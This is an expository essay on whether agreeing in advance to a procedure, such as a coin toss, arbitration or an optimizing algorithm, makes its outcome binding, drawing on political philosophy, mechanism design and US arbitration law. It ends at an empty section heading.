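# Agreeing in advance to accept an algorithm's decision: consent and legitimacy

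## What people agree to when they agree on a procedure

People who expect to disagree can agree in advance on how to decide the matter. They may name an arbitrator, hold a vote, draw lots or, increasingly, hand the decision to a computer program that optimizes some stated goal. Anyone who dislikes the result is then told that they agreed to the method. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have long argued about how good an answer that is.

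Suppose two sisters inherit a house. Neither can buy the other out and neither wants to sell, so they agree to toss a coin for it. The elder wins. The younger objects that the result is unfair because she has three children in a rented flat and her sister already owns a home. The elder answers that they both agreed to the toss.

The younger sister may be objecting for one of several reasons. She may think the agreement was defective, for instance because her sister pressed her into it. She may think the toss did not go as agreed. Or she may accept that the agreement and the toss were both sound and still find the result unacceptable. The first two objections have familiar remedies. The last is difficult because, if having agreed is not enough to settle it, the purpose of the agreement may be unclear.

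A procedure is a rule, an algorithm or a decision-maker that turns the parties' inputs into a decision. The coin is about the simplest example. An optimizer is a procedure that picks the option scoring highest on a stated objective, subject to stated constraints. The sisters could have used an optimizer that gives the house to whichever of them scores higher for housing need, provided she can pay for the upkeep.

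Had the sisters agreed to use that program as teenagers, they would have agreed ex ante, before either knew her own position. If they agree now, they do so at the interim stage, when each knows how many children she has and what she earns, but not what the program will decide. Complaints about the result come ex post, after the program has decided. The stage affects what people will agree to and how much they may later regret it.

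Legitimacy also has two senses. A decision has normative legitimacy if it has the authority it claims over the people it binds. It has perceived legitimacy if those people regard it as rightful and are willing to comply. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, call the second sense descriptive legitimacy and point out that the two can differ. The public, for example, regarded Enron and Volkswagen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came to light. They expect automated decisions to be especially prone to this, because people stop questioning systems they use every day and because computation makes decisions seem more objective than they are. The younger sister might hand over the keys without complaint and still have been wronged, or she might fight the result for years without having a valid claim.

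### Right answers and fair procedures

How much a procedure can justify depends on whether a right result exists independently of the procedure. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three kinds of case. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure certain to meet it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake equally. If the person who cuts the cake takes the last piece, they will cut equal slices to get as large a slice as possible. In imperfect procedural justice, the independent standard exists, but no feasible procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict defendants if and only if they committed the offence, but a trial that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard. If people make a series of fair bets, any resulting distribution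 of money is fair because it came from those bets.

Rawls adds that in the pure case somebody must actually carry out the procedure. Fair bets could have produced almost any distribution of money, so if that possibility were enough, almost any distribution would be just. The elder sister cannot justify keeping the house by saying she might well have won a toss they never held.

A coin toss between heirs with equal claims looks like pure procedural justice. The younger sister in effect denies this, because she thinks need is a standard for the right result and the coin was a poor way to meet it. Her consent counts against her, since by agreeing to a coin she apparently agreed to leave need out of the decision.

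An optimizer is harder to classify than a trial or a coin toss because its stated objective is an independent standard, but one the parties chose. Anyone with the data can check a result against that objective, and a program that misses a higher-scoring option has made a kind of error that a coin cannot make. Rawls similarly observes that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest net balance of satisfaction, already has a standard for judging every distribution and must regard institutions as more or less imperfect means to that end. If need really is the right basis for awarding the house, and the program measures need badly, the case resembles the trial. It is closer to a coin toss if the sisters had no standard in common and picked the objective only because they needed some way to decide. Two parties to the same agreement can disagree about which kind of procedure they accepted.

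### The argument from prior consent

The elder sister's reply has a form that recurs wherever people agree on a procedure. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The party agreed to the procedure.
2. The agreement was voluntary and informed.
3. The procedure ran as agreed.
4. The result lies within what the party agreed to.

The conclusion is that the party has no valid complaint about the result.

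Rawls's conditions for fair betting are similar. Players must enter freely and nobody may cheat, but he also requires each bet to have a zero expectation of gain, which none of the four premises does. Under the argument from prior consent, a gambler who knowingly accepted terrible odds would still be bound by the bet.

The first premise fails when someone merely believes the party would have agreed, or when somebody agreed on the party's behalf without authority. It also fails when people do not know that a procedure is being used. As Stone and Mittelstadt note, nobody can consent to something they are unaware of, and it is often unclear to the people affected when or how an institution is using a program to decide about them.

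On the second premise, Stone and Mittelstadt follow a common account, in which consent is informed if the person knows enough about the proposal to reach a well-considered decision, and voluntary if the person has reasonable alternatives. The sisters needed to know that the coin was fair and what was at stake, but not how it would land. Someone agreeing to a program's decision needs to know much more. Stone and Mittelstadt include the data that trained the program, how an institution has fitted it into its other systems, and what these choices imply for the results that person is likely to get. Standard-form contracts, which one side drafts and the other accepts unread, make both conditions hard to meet.

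If the elder sister tossed twice and reported only the second toss, the third premise fails. For an optimizer, the equivalents are a bug, wrong data about one party, or a weight that someone changed after the parties signed. The agreement still holds after such a failure, so the natural remedy is to rerun the procedure correctly. If consent was defective, however, there may be no valid agreement to return to.

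The fourth premise is about scope. The sisters tossed for the house, so the winner cannot claim their mother's savings as well. Even when Rawls describes a social system whose outcome is just, whatever it happens to be, he adds "at least so long as it is within a certain range". Both sisters had pictured each of the coin's two outcomes, but an optimizer may search among options that nobody listed, and the best-scoring one can be a surprise. The sisters' program might select renting the house to strangers and sending the rent to the younger sister as the best way to serve need. They agreed to that if they accepted anything that might satisfy the objective, but not if they agreed only to a choice of which sister would own the house, and people seldom specify which they mean.

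Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion still needs a reason why the earlier agreement removes an objection that someone could otherwise make to the outcome. Philosophers accept that consent can sometimes do this. Chwang, writing about consent to medical and research interventions, uses the term "moral magic" for the way prior consent sometimes determines whether an intervention is permissible. But a patient who consents to an operation usually consents to a particular act, whereas someone who loses under a procedure consented to a method, and her loss is one of the outcomes it could produce.

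### Why a decision binds the person it goes against

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people in a dispute each appeal to right reason but mean their own. Since no one's reason is naturally binding on both sides, they have to appoint an arbitrator or judge and accept the decision. Otherwise they will come to blows or the dispute will stay open. Hobbes compared people who insist on their own reason to card players who, after the trump has turned up, want to treat whatever suit they hold most of as trumps. His laws of nature require people to submit disputes to an arbitrator, and they bar anyone from judging their own cause or arbitrating when they stand to gain from one side's victory. They also require people to draw lots for a thing they can neither divide nor use in common.

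Hobbes's argument rests on the harm of having no procedure. It explains why the loser may not reopen the matter merely by repeating that the decision was wrong. If that were enough, appointing the arbitrator would have achieved nothing. The argument is less useful for determining when a decision is so bad that the parties are no longer bound by it.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described more exactly how an arbitrator's decision affects the parties' own reasons. The arbitrator should base the decision on considerations that already apply to the parties, such as who paid for the disputed fence and what they had promised each other. Raz calls the decision a dependent reason because it sums up these considerations. It also replaces them, which he calls pre-emption. A party who has lost cannot weigh the decision against the original considerations, because the decision already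 takes account of them and the parties agreed to follow the arbitrator's judgement of the balance instead of their own.

On Raz's account, a party may disregard the decision if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turns up. An authority's decisions may also not be binding when they are clearly mistaken, but Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. Someone who adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number has made a small error that anyone can see at once. A total that is wrong by thousands may look normal until somebody does the sum again. A rule that allows challenges for clear mistakes is compatible with pre-emption because people can spot these mistakes without going back over the whole case, as they would have to under a rule that allows challenges for large mistakes.

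Raz also has a more general test for authority, the normal justification thesis. Roughly, a person is under someone else's authority if they are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following that person's directives than by deciding alone. On this test, agreement is only part of what makes an arbitrator's decision binding, because the arbitrator must also be likely to do better than the parties would.

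This account only partly fits an optimizer. The output can reflect the considerations that somebody wrote into the objective and the constraints. If one of the younger sister's children is disabled and the need score leaves out disability, the output does not reflect the disability, and it is hard to see how the output could have replaced it as a consideration. The account fits a coin toss even less well, because a toss reflects no considerations at all. Any reason to stand by a toss has to come from Hobbes's argument or from the duty to keep a promise.

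### Accepting a risk and accepting a loss

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (1980) argued in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm* that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided there was no fraud or duress. He used this example to support the broader claim that people consent to legal rules that maximize a society's wealth, including the people who lose when a court applies them. On this view, an entrepreneur ruined by a better competitor has no complaint, because the returns of the trade already included a premium for that risk. Likewise, drivers who go uncompensated under a negligence rule would have preferred the rule beforehand if it made driving cheaper overall.

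Jules Coleman replied in the same year, in *Efficiency, Utility, and Wealth Maximization*, that accepting a risk of loss is different from consenting to the loss. The ticket buyer chose to risk losing and hoped not to lose. Coleman is right about the word "consent", but that doesn't settle whether the loser has a valid complaint. The younger sister did not consent to staying in a rented flat, but she did consent to a coin toss that could have that result, and she would have kept the house had she won. If she has no valid complaint, it is because she took an equal chance and would have held her sister to the result. That reason rests on fairness and keeping one's word, which Posner's formula leaves out.

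Someone who loses a coin toss might ask for another. If equal chances made the first toss fair, a second would make the chances equal again, and so would every toss after it. Critics have raised this problem against theories that judge fairness by people's expectations. Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing Risky Social Situations*, cites an answer that the economists Epstein and Segal gave in 1992: such a theory can let decisions depend on the past and compute expectations only at the relevant time, so a coin that has been tossed need not be tossed again.

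Posner's drivers raise a different problem, since they never agreed to anything. In *Why Efficiency?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980) objected that people do not consent to a rule merely because it is in their interest. He had made the underlying argument in 1973 against Rawls, who derives principles of justice from what people would agree to if they did not know their own talents and tastes. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote in *The Original Position*, "is no contract at all". Suppose the owner of a painting does not know its value on Monday and would have sold it for $100, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court may not force the owner to sell it for $100 on Wednesday because the owner would have accepted that price on Monday.

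Dworkin explains the mistake by distinguishing two senses of interest. Before a race, a gambler's antecedent interest is to back the horse that offers the best odds, even if it then loses, while the gambler's actual interest is to back the winner. Antecedent interest depends on what the person knows at the time, so it changes as the race goes on. Selling a ticket on a longshot for twice its price may be sensible before the start, but that does not entitle anyone to take the ticket for that sum when the longshot is about to win.

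Hypothetical agreement has some uses. When a poker player discovers mid-hand that the deck is a card short and tells the others they would have agreed to throw the hand in, the player is really pointing out that this is the fair solution. A doctor who gives blood to an unconscious patient can properly appeal to what the patient would have wanted at that moment. But neither use justifies holding people to a bargain they never made once circumstances have changed.

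The same essay supports the elder sister. Dworkin holds that if a group actually contracted in advance to settle its disputes in a particular way, the contract is an argument in itself, separate from people's reasons for signing. It counts even against a party who miscalculated. If the owner had really sold the painting on Monday, the sale would be a strong reason to hold the owner to it. A ministry or company that defends its algorithm by saying that people would have agreed to it has no such argument, and can offer at most a reason for thinking the algorithm fair.

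### When everyone expected to gain

Perhaps a procedure can be justified without consent if it gives every party a better prospect than the alternatives. This defence rests on the ex ante Pareto principle, under which an option should be chosen if it has higher expected utility for every person than every other option. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that the principle conflicts with a basic requirement of rationality in some cases.

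In one example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind without treatment. Teresa, a stranger, can make only one of two medicines and must give the same one to both. The safe medicine leaves each boy with a considerable visual impairment, an outcome valued at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The risky medicine leaves one boy with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, valued at 0.65. Each boy is equally likely to be the one with full sight.

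| Medicine | Boy | First state | Second state | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Safe | Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Risky | Bill | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

Ex ante Pareto selects the risky medicine, since it gives both boys an expected utility of 0.825 rather than 0.8. Risk aversion does not change this, because Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve define the utility scale so that an option has higher expected utility exactly when an ideally rational guardian, considering only the child's self-interest, would prefer it.

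Now suppose Teresa knew that the first state would come about. The risky medicine would then give Adam 0.2 more than the safe one and Bill 0.15 less, leaving Bill the worse off of the two. Teresa cares about inequality and gives enough extra weight to whoever is worse off that she would choose the safe medicine. (Any weight above four-thirds, which is 0.2 divided by 0.15, is enough.) She would also choose it if she knew that the second state would come about, where the boys' positions are reversed. These are the only two states, so she can work out what she would choose with full information even though she lacks it. She should therefore choose the safe medicine now, according to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle of full information. The two guardians agree on the risky medicine only because neither knows which boy will lose.

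The argument depends on giving priority to the worse off. A utilitarian prefers a total of 1.65 to 1.6 in both states and sees no conflict. The argument also depends on how much a lost chance matters. On one view of fairness, Bill's 0.65 is less unfair if he had an even chance of full sight, even after he has lost. Someone who gives this enough weight can choose the risky medicine even with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not settle this question. The sisters' dispute is almost entirely about it, since the younger one has only a past chance.

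According to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, it matters less than one might expect whether the people affected are adults who can speak for themselves. Deferring to a badly informed preference may do little for a person's autonomy, and autonomy covers only choices that the person has a right to make. The medicine belongs to Teresa, so the choice of how to use it is not theirs. But an agent whom both parties have asked to serve their expected interests may well have good reason to do what both prefer.

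The sisters own the house and had every right to gamble for it, so the argument does not invalidate their toss. It does count against a public body that chooses the rule itself and defends it by citing everyone's prospects. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve began with such a case, the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The task force judged that the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, but routine screening would have considerably helped those with undiagnosed cancer. They argue that officials with a duty of distributive justice should not treat a marginal expected gain for each person as sufficient reason for a policy.

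Agreement can also rest on incompatible beliefs. Suppose each sister accepts the housing-need program because she is 70 per cent sure that it will favour her. Both expect to gain, but at least one of them has misjudged her chances. Mongin (2017) calls unanimity without unanimous reasons spurious and denies it any normative standing. This objection weakens ex ante Pareto more than it weakens an actual promise. People who bet against each other on a horse race usually disagree about the horses, and the loser still owes the stake, but their agreement is poor evidence that the bet was good for both of them.

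It is unclear what "better for everyone ex ante" means. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle lacks a complete definition because a person's prospects can vary with how she is described. Suppose the younger sister will lose the toss. She has an even chance of the house when described as "the younger sister", but no chance when described as "the sister who will lose".

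Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, defends a related principle for the narrower purpose of combining several measures of an algorithm's accuracy and fairness into one overall value. Kinney imagines one agent for each measure, who cares only about that measure. If every such agent is indifferent between two lotteries over the measures, the overall evaluation should be indifferent as well. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the overall value must be a weighted sum of the measures. Kinney concedes that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's objection is powerful where the utilities stand for the well-being of real people, but replies that these agents are hypothetical. The designer of an optimizer that adds up the interests of the actual parties to a dispute cannot give that reply.

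### Decisions that people could not refuse

Either sister could have declined the toss. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people subject to automated decisions often cannot decline. There may be only one provider, as when a criminal court uses a risk-assessment tool on a defendant, or every provider in a sector may use an automated system. An alternative may also exist but be out of reach, like a public school without algorithmic admissions that is too far away to attend. People with little money or social standing have the fewest alternatives, so if legitimacy requires consent, they are the most likely to be subject to illegitimate systems.

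Better disclosure could reduce ignorance about these systems, but Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some of the public will remain unable or unwilling to understand them well enough to consent meaningfully. They conclude that consent can at best legitimize less consequential systems, where people can reasonably choose to go without the service.

The absence of consent does not by itself make a decision illegitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a lender or employer who already holds legitimate power needs no new authorization to keep using it. They are concerned with the new relationships that automation sometimes creates. When courts adopted the COMPAS risk tool, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. A more accurate or fairer tool would not supply the missing authority, just as a person who would manage a friend's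 money better than the friend does has no right to take it over. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, likewise requires justified ends, legitimate procedures and proper authority together. Stone and Mittelstadt cautiously propose that proper authority could come from democratic authorization, which would give the people a system governs equal influence over decisions about it.

Their test for voluntariness is strict. A patient with only one possible treatment has no reasonable alternative, yet doctors still treat that patient's signature as consent. The difference may be that a doctor will not treat a patient who refuses, whereas a court can run its risk tool on a defendant who has refused.

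## Why signing early makes better bargains possible and regret more likely

The sisters would probably have agreed to the housing-need program more readily as teenagers than after each had worked out her own score. Economists have proved that people who commit themselves before they know their own position can agree on procedures that some of them would refuse once they knew it, and that these procedures can produce more for the group as a whole. When they learn their position, the people who would have refused want to leave the agreement.

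### Honest reports and willing parties

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into a decision, and usually into payments as well. Its designer has to allow for the possibility that people will lie in their reports or refuse to take part.

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each party does best by reporting honestly when the others are honest. Strategy-proofness is stricter, since honesty must be best whatever the others report. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains why any limit on incentive-compatible mechanisms also applies to every form of bargaining, including bluffing and haggling. Suppose people settle into a pattern of bluffing under a given set of rules. A mediator could ask them for the truth, work out how each would have bluffed, and carry out the result. Nobody would gain by lying, because the mediator already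 bluffs for them as well as they could themselves, so this procedure is incentive-compatible and leads to the same outcome as the original bargaining.

Individual rationality, also called the participation constraint, requires that a party expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. The condition becomes stricter as the party learns more. Ex ante, taking part only has to be worthwhile on average over all the positions the party might turn out to have. At the interim stage, it has to be worthwhile in each of those positions. Ex post, it has to be worthwhile under every result, so nobody ends up worse off than if they had stayed out.

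### A sale between two people who know their own minds

Suppose a seller owns a violin that is worth s to him and b to a buyer. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and each person learns only their own. Both care only about their average gain.

A sale is worth making whenever b exceeds s, which happens half the time. The sale creates a gain of b − s, which the price divides between the buyer and the seller. This gain averages one-third when b exceeds s, so efficient trade yields an expected gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

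Ordinary haggling does not achieve this. Suppose both write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The buyer has reason to write less than b, and the seller to write more than s. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, cite an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, in which the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2s/3 + 1/4. If b is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the buyer offers 0.48, the seller asks 0.58, and they miss a sale that would have gained them 0.1 between them. They trade only when b exceeds s by more than 1/4.

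Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no set of rules can produce every worthwhile sale and no others if the parties already know their own values, either may refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money.

To see why, suppose an incentive-compatible mechanism brings about exactly the worthwhile sales. A buyer with value b gets the violin whenever s is below b, which has probability b. Her expected gain must rise with b at that rate. If it rose more slowly, a buyer with a slightly higher value could report the lower one and keep the extra value whenever she got the violin. If it rose faster, the buyer with the lower value would gain by reporting the higher one. These increases add up, so the expected gain of a buyer with value b must be b²/2 more than that of a buyer with value 0. By the same reasoning, the expected gain of a seller with cost s must be (1 − s)²/2 more than that of a seller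 with cost 1.

Each of these advantages averages 1/6, so they total 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6. The expected gains of the buyer with value 0 and the seller with cost 1 must therefore add up to −1/6, so at least one of them would do better to stay out. An outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 per deal to keep everyone in.

Without a subsidy, the mechanism must block some worthwhile sales. Selling to a buyer with value b increases the gain it must leave to every buyer with a higher value, a fraction 1 − b of all buyers. Buying from a seller with cost s increases the gain it must leave to every seller with a lower cost, a fraction s of all sellers. Each sale therefore produces a gain of b − s but adds 1 − b + s to what the mechanism must leave to buyers and sellers. The gains are large enough only if b − s averages at least 1/2 over the sales that take place, and it would average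 1/3 if every worthwhile sale took place.

The best sales to give up are those with the smallest gaps. If a sale happens only when the gap is at least k, the average gap is k + (1 − k)/3, which reaches 1/2 when k is 1/4. Sales then happen with probability (3/4)²/2 = 9/32, and the expected gain is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, about 84 per cent of 1/6. The haggling game achieves the same expected gain, so for these two people it is as good as any procedure that both would join.

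The buyer and seller do worse if a broker controls the only way to trade and keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the broker earns most by allowing a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The expected gain from trade then falls to 1/12, and half of that goes to the broker.

The theorem requires values spread over overlapping ranges. If the seller's cost could only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 would bring about every worthwhile sale. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites other exceptions, including markets with very many traders, which come close to efficiency, and some deals in which an uninformed third person can absorb a surplus or deficit. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies when two people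 with two assets can trade efficiently and voluntarily.

### The same sale, agreed before either knows

If the two sign before the buyer has played the violin and before the seller knows whether he will still need it, only the ex ante condition applies. A mechanism that brings about every worthwhile sale then becomes possible.

One way to get honest reports is to make each party bear the effect of its report on the other. If the violin changes hands, the buyer pays s, its value to the seller, and the seller receives b, its value to the buyer. Honesty is then best whatever the other person reports, but someone has to cover the difference, b − s, which averages 1/6 per deal. In 1979 the economist Kenneth Arrow and, separately, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentives and Incomplete Information* showed how to avoid this deficit by using the expected effect instead of the actual one.

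1. When the buyer reports b, the seller gives up the violin whenever s is below b. This costs him b²/2 on average, so the buyer pays b²/2.
2. When the seller reports s, the buyer gets the violin whenever b is above s. This is worth (1 − s²)/2 to her on average, so the seller receives (1 − s²)/2.
3. The buyer funds what the seller receives, and the seller gets what the buyer pays. Neither can change the part that depends on the other's report, so this does not affect their honesty. The buyer's total payment is b²/2 + (1 − s²)/2.
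4. That payment averages 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. The violin is worth 1/3 to the buyer on average, counting the times she does not get it, so she would lose 1/6. The seller gives up 1/6 on average and would gain 1/3. To split the gain equally, he returns a fixed 1/4.

The buyer therefore pays b²/2 + (1 − s²)/2 − 1/4, whether or not the violin changes hands, and when signing, each side expects to gain 1/12. Suppose a buyer with value b reports r. She gets the violin with probability r and expects br − r²/2, apart from amounts she cannot influence. This is highest when r equals b, so she does best by reporting her true value.

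| b | s | Violin sold? | Buyer pays seller | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.530 | 0.370 | 0.030 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.305 | 0.295 | −0.195 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | No | 0.170 | −0.170 | 0.170 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | No | 0.050 | −0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | No | −0.150 | 0.150 | −0.150 |

In the third row, the buyer pays 0.17 and gets nothing. In the last, the seller keeps his violin but has to pay the buyer 0.15.

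The mechanism needs an agreed estimate of how likely each value is. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, recall that Zeckhauser once used a version of it to offer Arrow a necktie during a seminar at Stanford, with the audience helping to estimate what Arrow might pay. They add that the method can fail when one party's private information directly affects the other's welfare, as when only a polluter knows how harmful its emissions are. It can also fail when the parties' private information is correlated, because they may then know more about the expected effects than whoever sets the payments.

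### Who would rather leave

Once the buyer learns b, she expects to get the violin with probability b, which is worth b² to her. She expects to pay b²/2 + 1/12, so her expected gain is b²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if b is below the square root of 1/6, or about 0.41. Once the seller learns s, his expected gain is (1 − s)²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if s is above about 0.59. In about 65 per cent of deals, at least one of them would rather leave.

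The worst-placed buyer and the worst-placed seller each expect to lose 1/12, which adds up to the 1/6 that the theorem requires. A larger fixed refund would satisfy more buyers but fewer sellers. No change to the payments would satisfy everyone and keep every worthwhile sale, so this regret is not evidence of bad drafting.

### Changing the agreement by consent

A party who walks out alone breaks the agreement, but both parties can also agree to change it. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, studied when people who already know their own positions would do so. They call a decision rule incentive-efficient if no other incentive-compatible rule would be better for everyone, and the test has different versions depending on the stage at which people judge their welfare. In one of their examples, everyone might vote to replace an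 incentive-efficient rule, because proposing a change or voting for one can reveal private information that alters what people prefer. A durable rule can withstand such a vote, and they proved that some efficient rules are durable.

In the violin agreement, learning that the other party wants to cancel can change a party's mind. Suppose b is 0.3 and s is 0.7. Each party, knowing only their own number, expects to lose about 0.04 and would like to cancel. But if the buyer hears that the seller would also like to cancel, she can infer that s is above 0.59. There will then be no sale, and he will on average have to pay her about 0.03, so she should now want to keep the agreement. Their gains always add up to the gain from trade, which is never negative, so cancelling cannot make both better off.

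Negotiating over the procedure can reveal information. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, Crawford (1985) found that this may further limit what people can achieve if they contract after learning their private information, but that at least one way of organizing the negotiation avoids this loss. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still holds, because it applies to any bargaining game that either party may refuse to join.

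Parties may also renegotiate after the procedure has produced a result. In the haggling game with b at 0.6 and s at 0.5, the buyer and seller can work out each other's values from the two prices and see that they have missed a sale worth 0.1. Both would gain by trading at 0.55. But if they had expected a second chance, they would have had reason to write different prices. The calculated results therefore hold only if both will really walk away from a sale they know to be worthwhile.

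*Renegotiation-proof Mechanism Design* (Neeman and Pavlov, 2010) shows that this is a general problem. When each party's payoff depends only on its own private information, a result can withstand later renegotiation only if it is efficient, since otherwise the parties would change it. Expected-externality payments meet this condition. When the buyer owes 0.17 and gets nothing, the seller still has the violin and values it more, so any change that helps the buyer hurts the seller. However, the paper also describes a similar sale, where the buyer's value is 0 or 2 and the seller's is 1 or 3, in which no renegotiation-proof procedure would be acceptable to both parties once they knew their values. A procedure they would both accept at that point leaves some worthwhile sales unmade, so they will be tempted to renegotiate together. Signing before they know their values avoids this, but one of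 them will often want to back out alone.

### Holding a party who wants to leave

The early agreement is worth 1/6 only if both parties expect it to hold. They can ensure this by handing over the stakes at the start. The buyer's payment can be anything from −0.25 to 0.75. If she deposits 0.75 with an escrow agent, and the seller deposits the violin and 0.25, the agent can carry out any result without further help from either.

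A bond, which a party forfeits by leaving, can be smaller, but its size depends on when the party can leave. Before anyone reports, nobody expects to lose more than 1/12, so a bond slightly larger than that is enough if nobody can leave later. Once the result is known, the buyer can lose up to 1/4 by complying. The seller can lose nearly 3/4, because when both values are close to 1 he may have to sell the violin for about 1/4. If the parties can still leave at that point, the bond must be at least as large as these losses.

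Who receives the forfeited money also matters. Neeman and Pavlov point out that, with only two parties, a penalty that leaves both worse off is not credible, because the parties would renegotiate it. A penalty payable to a third person is harder to undo, since that person would have to agree to give up the money.

Bonds also require wealth. In an example from Myerson's lecture, a manager could abuse control of a project costing 100, and investors can expect a profit only if the manager puts more than 40 in personal assets at risk. A poor buyer might gain as much as a rich one from signing early but be unable to offer the security that would make her promise believable.

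Exclusion can replace a deposit when the parties deal repeatedly. If they face the same kind of sale every month, with new values each time, the right to take part next month is worth 1/12 to each of them, as much as the worst expected loss before anyone reports. A seller who has just learned that he must lose nearly 3/4 would need the prospect of about nine more rounds to stay. The threat is much weaker if people who leave can go back to haggling, which is worth 9/128 to each per round, because they then lose only about 0.013 a round by being excluded.

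A court can enforce the agreement without finding out what the violin is really worth to either party, because the payment depends only on the two reports. But whoever runs the procedure may need to make a commitment too. A seller who ran the mechanism and learned that the buyer valued violins at 0.9 could charge her more next time, and if she expected this, she might not report honestly. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) analyses designers with limited power to commit by treating what the designer learns as part of the mechanism.

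### What the participation constraint takes for granted

In the violin example, staying out means that the seller keeps the violin and the buyer keeps her money. The theory takes this starting point as given and doesn't determine who ought to own what. Myerson notes that participation constraints represent people's property rights before they trade, and that changing those rights can change what is possible. In his example, one person values an object at either $0 or $80 and the other at either $20 or $100. If the first person owns it, no incentive-compatible procedure that both would join guarantees that it ends up with whoever values it more. If the second person owns it, letting them trade at a fixed price of $50 if both agree does guarantee this.

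The theory also doesn't explain why people should be free to refuse. In Myerson's project example, society could profit even from a manager with no assets by dropping the participation constraint and threatening severe punishment for failure. Myerson calls this "a terrible solution" because it amounts to conscription. That judgement comes from outside the model, in which conscription raises society's expected profit.

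The model also assumes that both people were equally ignorant when they signed, estimated the odds correctly and did not mind risk. Real parties usually know something about their own position, and a buyer who already suspected that b was low might have refused to sign. Someone who dislikes risk might reasonably refuse a contract under which she could pay 0.17 for nothing, even though she would gain on average. And, as in Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's case of the two boys, a better prospect for everyone may not justify a choice that leaves one person badly off.

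The buyer whose b is 0.3 has the same expected loss whether she fully understood the contract or the seller misled her about the odds, so the theory predicts that she will want to leave in both cases. But if he misled her, she has a good reason not to pay, and if she understood the contract, she has to explain why she should keep the gains when b is high but not bear the losses when it is low.

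## Arbitration clauses: when courts hold the loser to the award

An arbitration clause commits the parties to a contract to take future disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, is normally final. A party who loses may want to leave the agreement for the same reason as the violin buyer who learns that her b is 0.3. United States law makes this very difficult, even when the arbitrator has made a serious mistake.

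### From clause to judgment

Before the twentieth century, American courts generally let either side revoke an agreement to arbitrate at any time before the award. Sovern, Greenberg and colleagues (2015), in *“Whimsy Little Contracts” with Unexpected Consequences*, explain that the other side could sue for breach, but the damages were too small and speculative to hold anyone to the agreement. Business groups led by the New York Chamber of Commerce campaigned for a change, and in 1925 Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act.

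Section 2 of the Federal Arbitration Act makes a written arbitration clause in a commercial contract "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would undo any contract, such as fraud. Suppose a manufacturer has signed such a clause with a supplier and later sues over faulty parts. Section 3 requires the court to halt the lawsuit, and section 4 requires it to send an unwilling party to arbitration. After the award, the winner can ask a court to confirm it, and under section 9 the court "must grant" the request unless it vacates or corrects the award. The winner can then enforce the confirmed award like any other judgment.

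The Act's text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration* (2024), gives four grounds in section 10 for vacating an award:

1. Someone procured the award by corruption, fraud or undue means.
2. An arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt.
3. The arbitrators were guilty of misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence, or of other misbehaviour that prejudiced a party's rights.
4. The arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so imperfectly that they produced no final and definite award on the matter.

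The list does not include mistakes about the facts or the law. Section 11 lets a court correct an evident miscalculation or a misdescription of property, which fits Raz's view that clear mistakes are safer to reopen than large ones.

The Act therefore gives the loser a remedy in most cases where prior consent doesn't justify enforcing the award. A party who signed because of fraud can rely on the exception in section 2, and one whose arbitrator took a bribe or ruled on matters outside the dispute can rely on section 10, but a party who objects only that the award is wrong has no remedy.

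### Why an error stands

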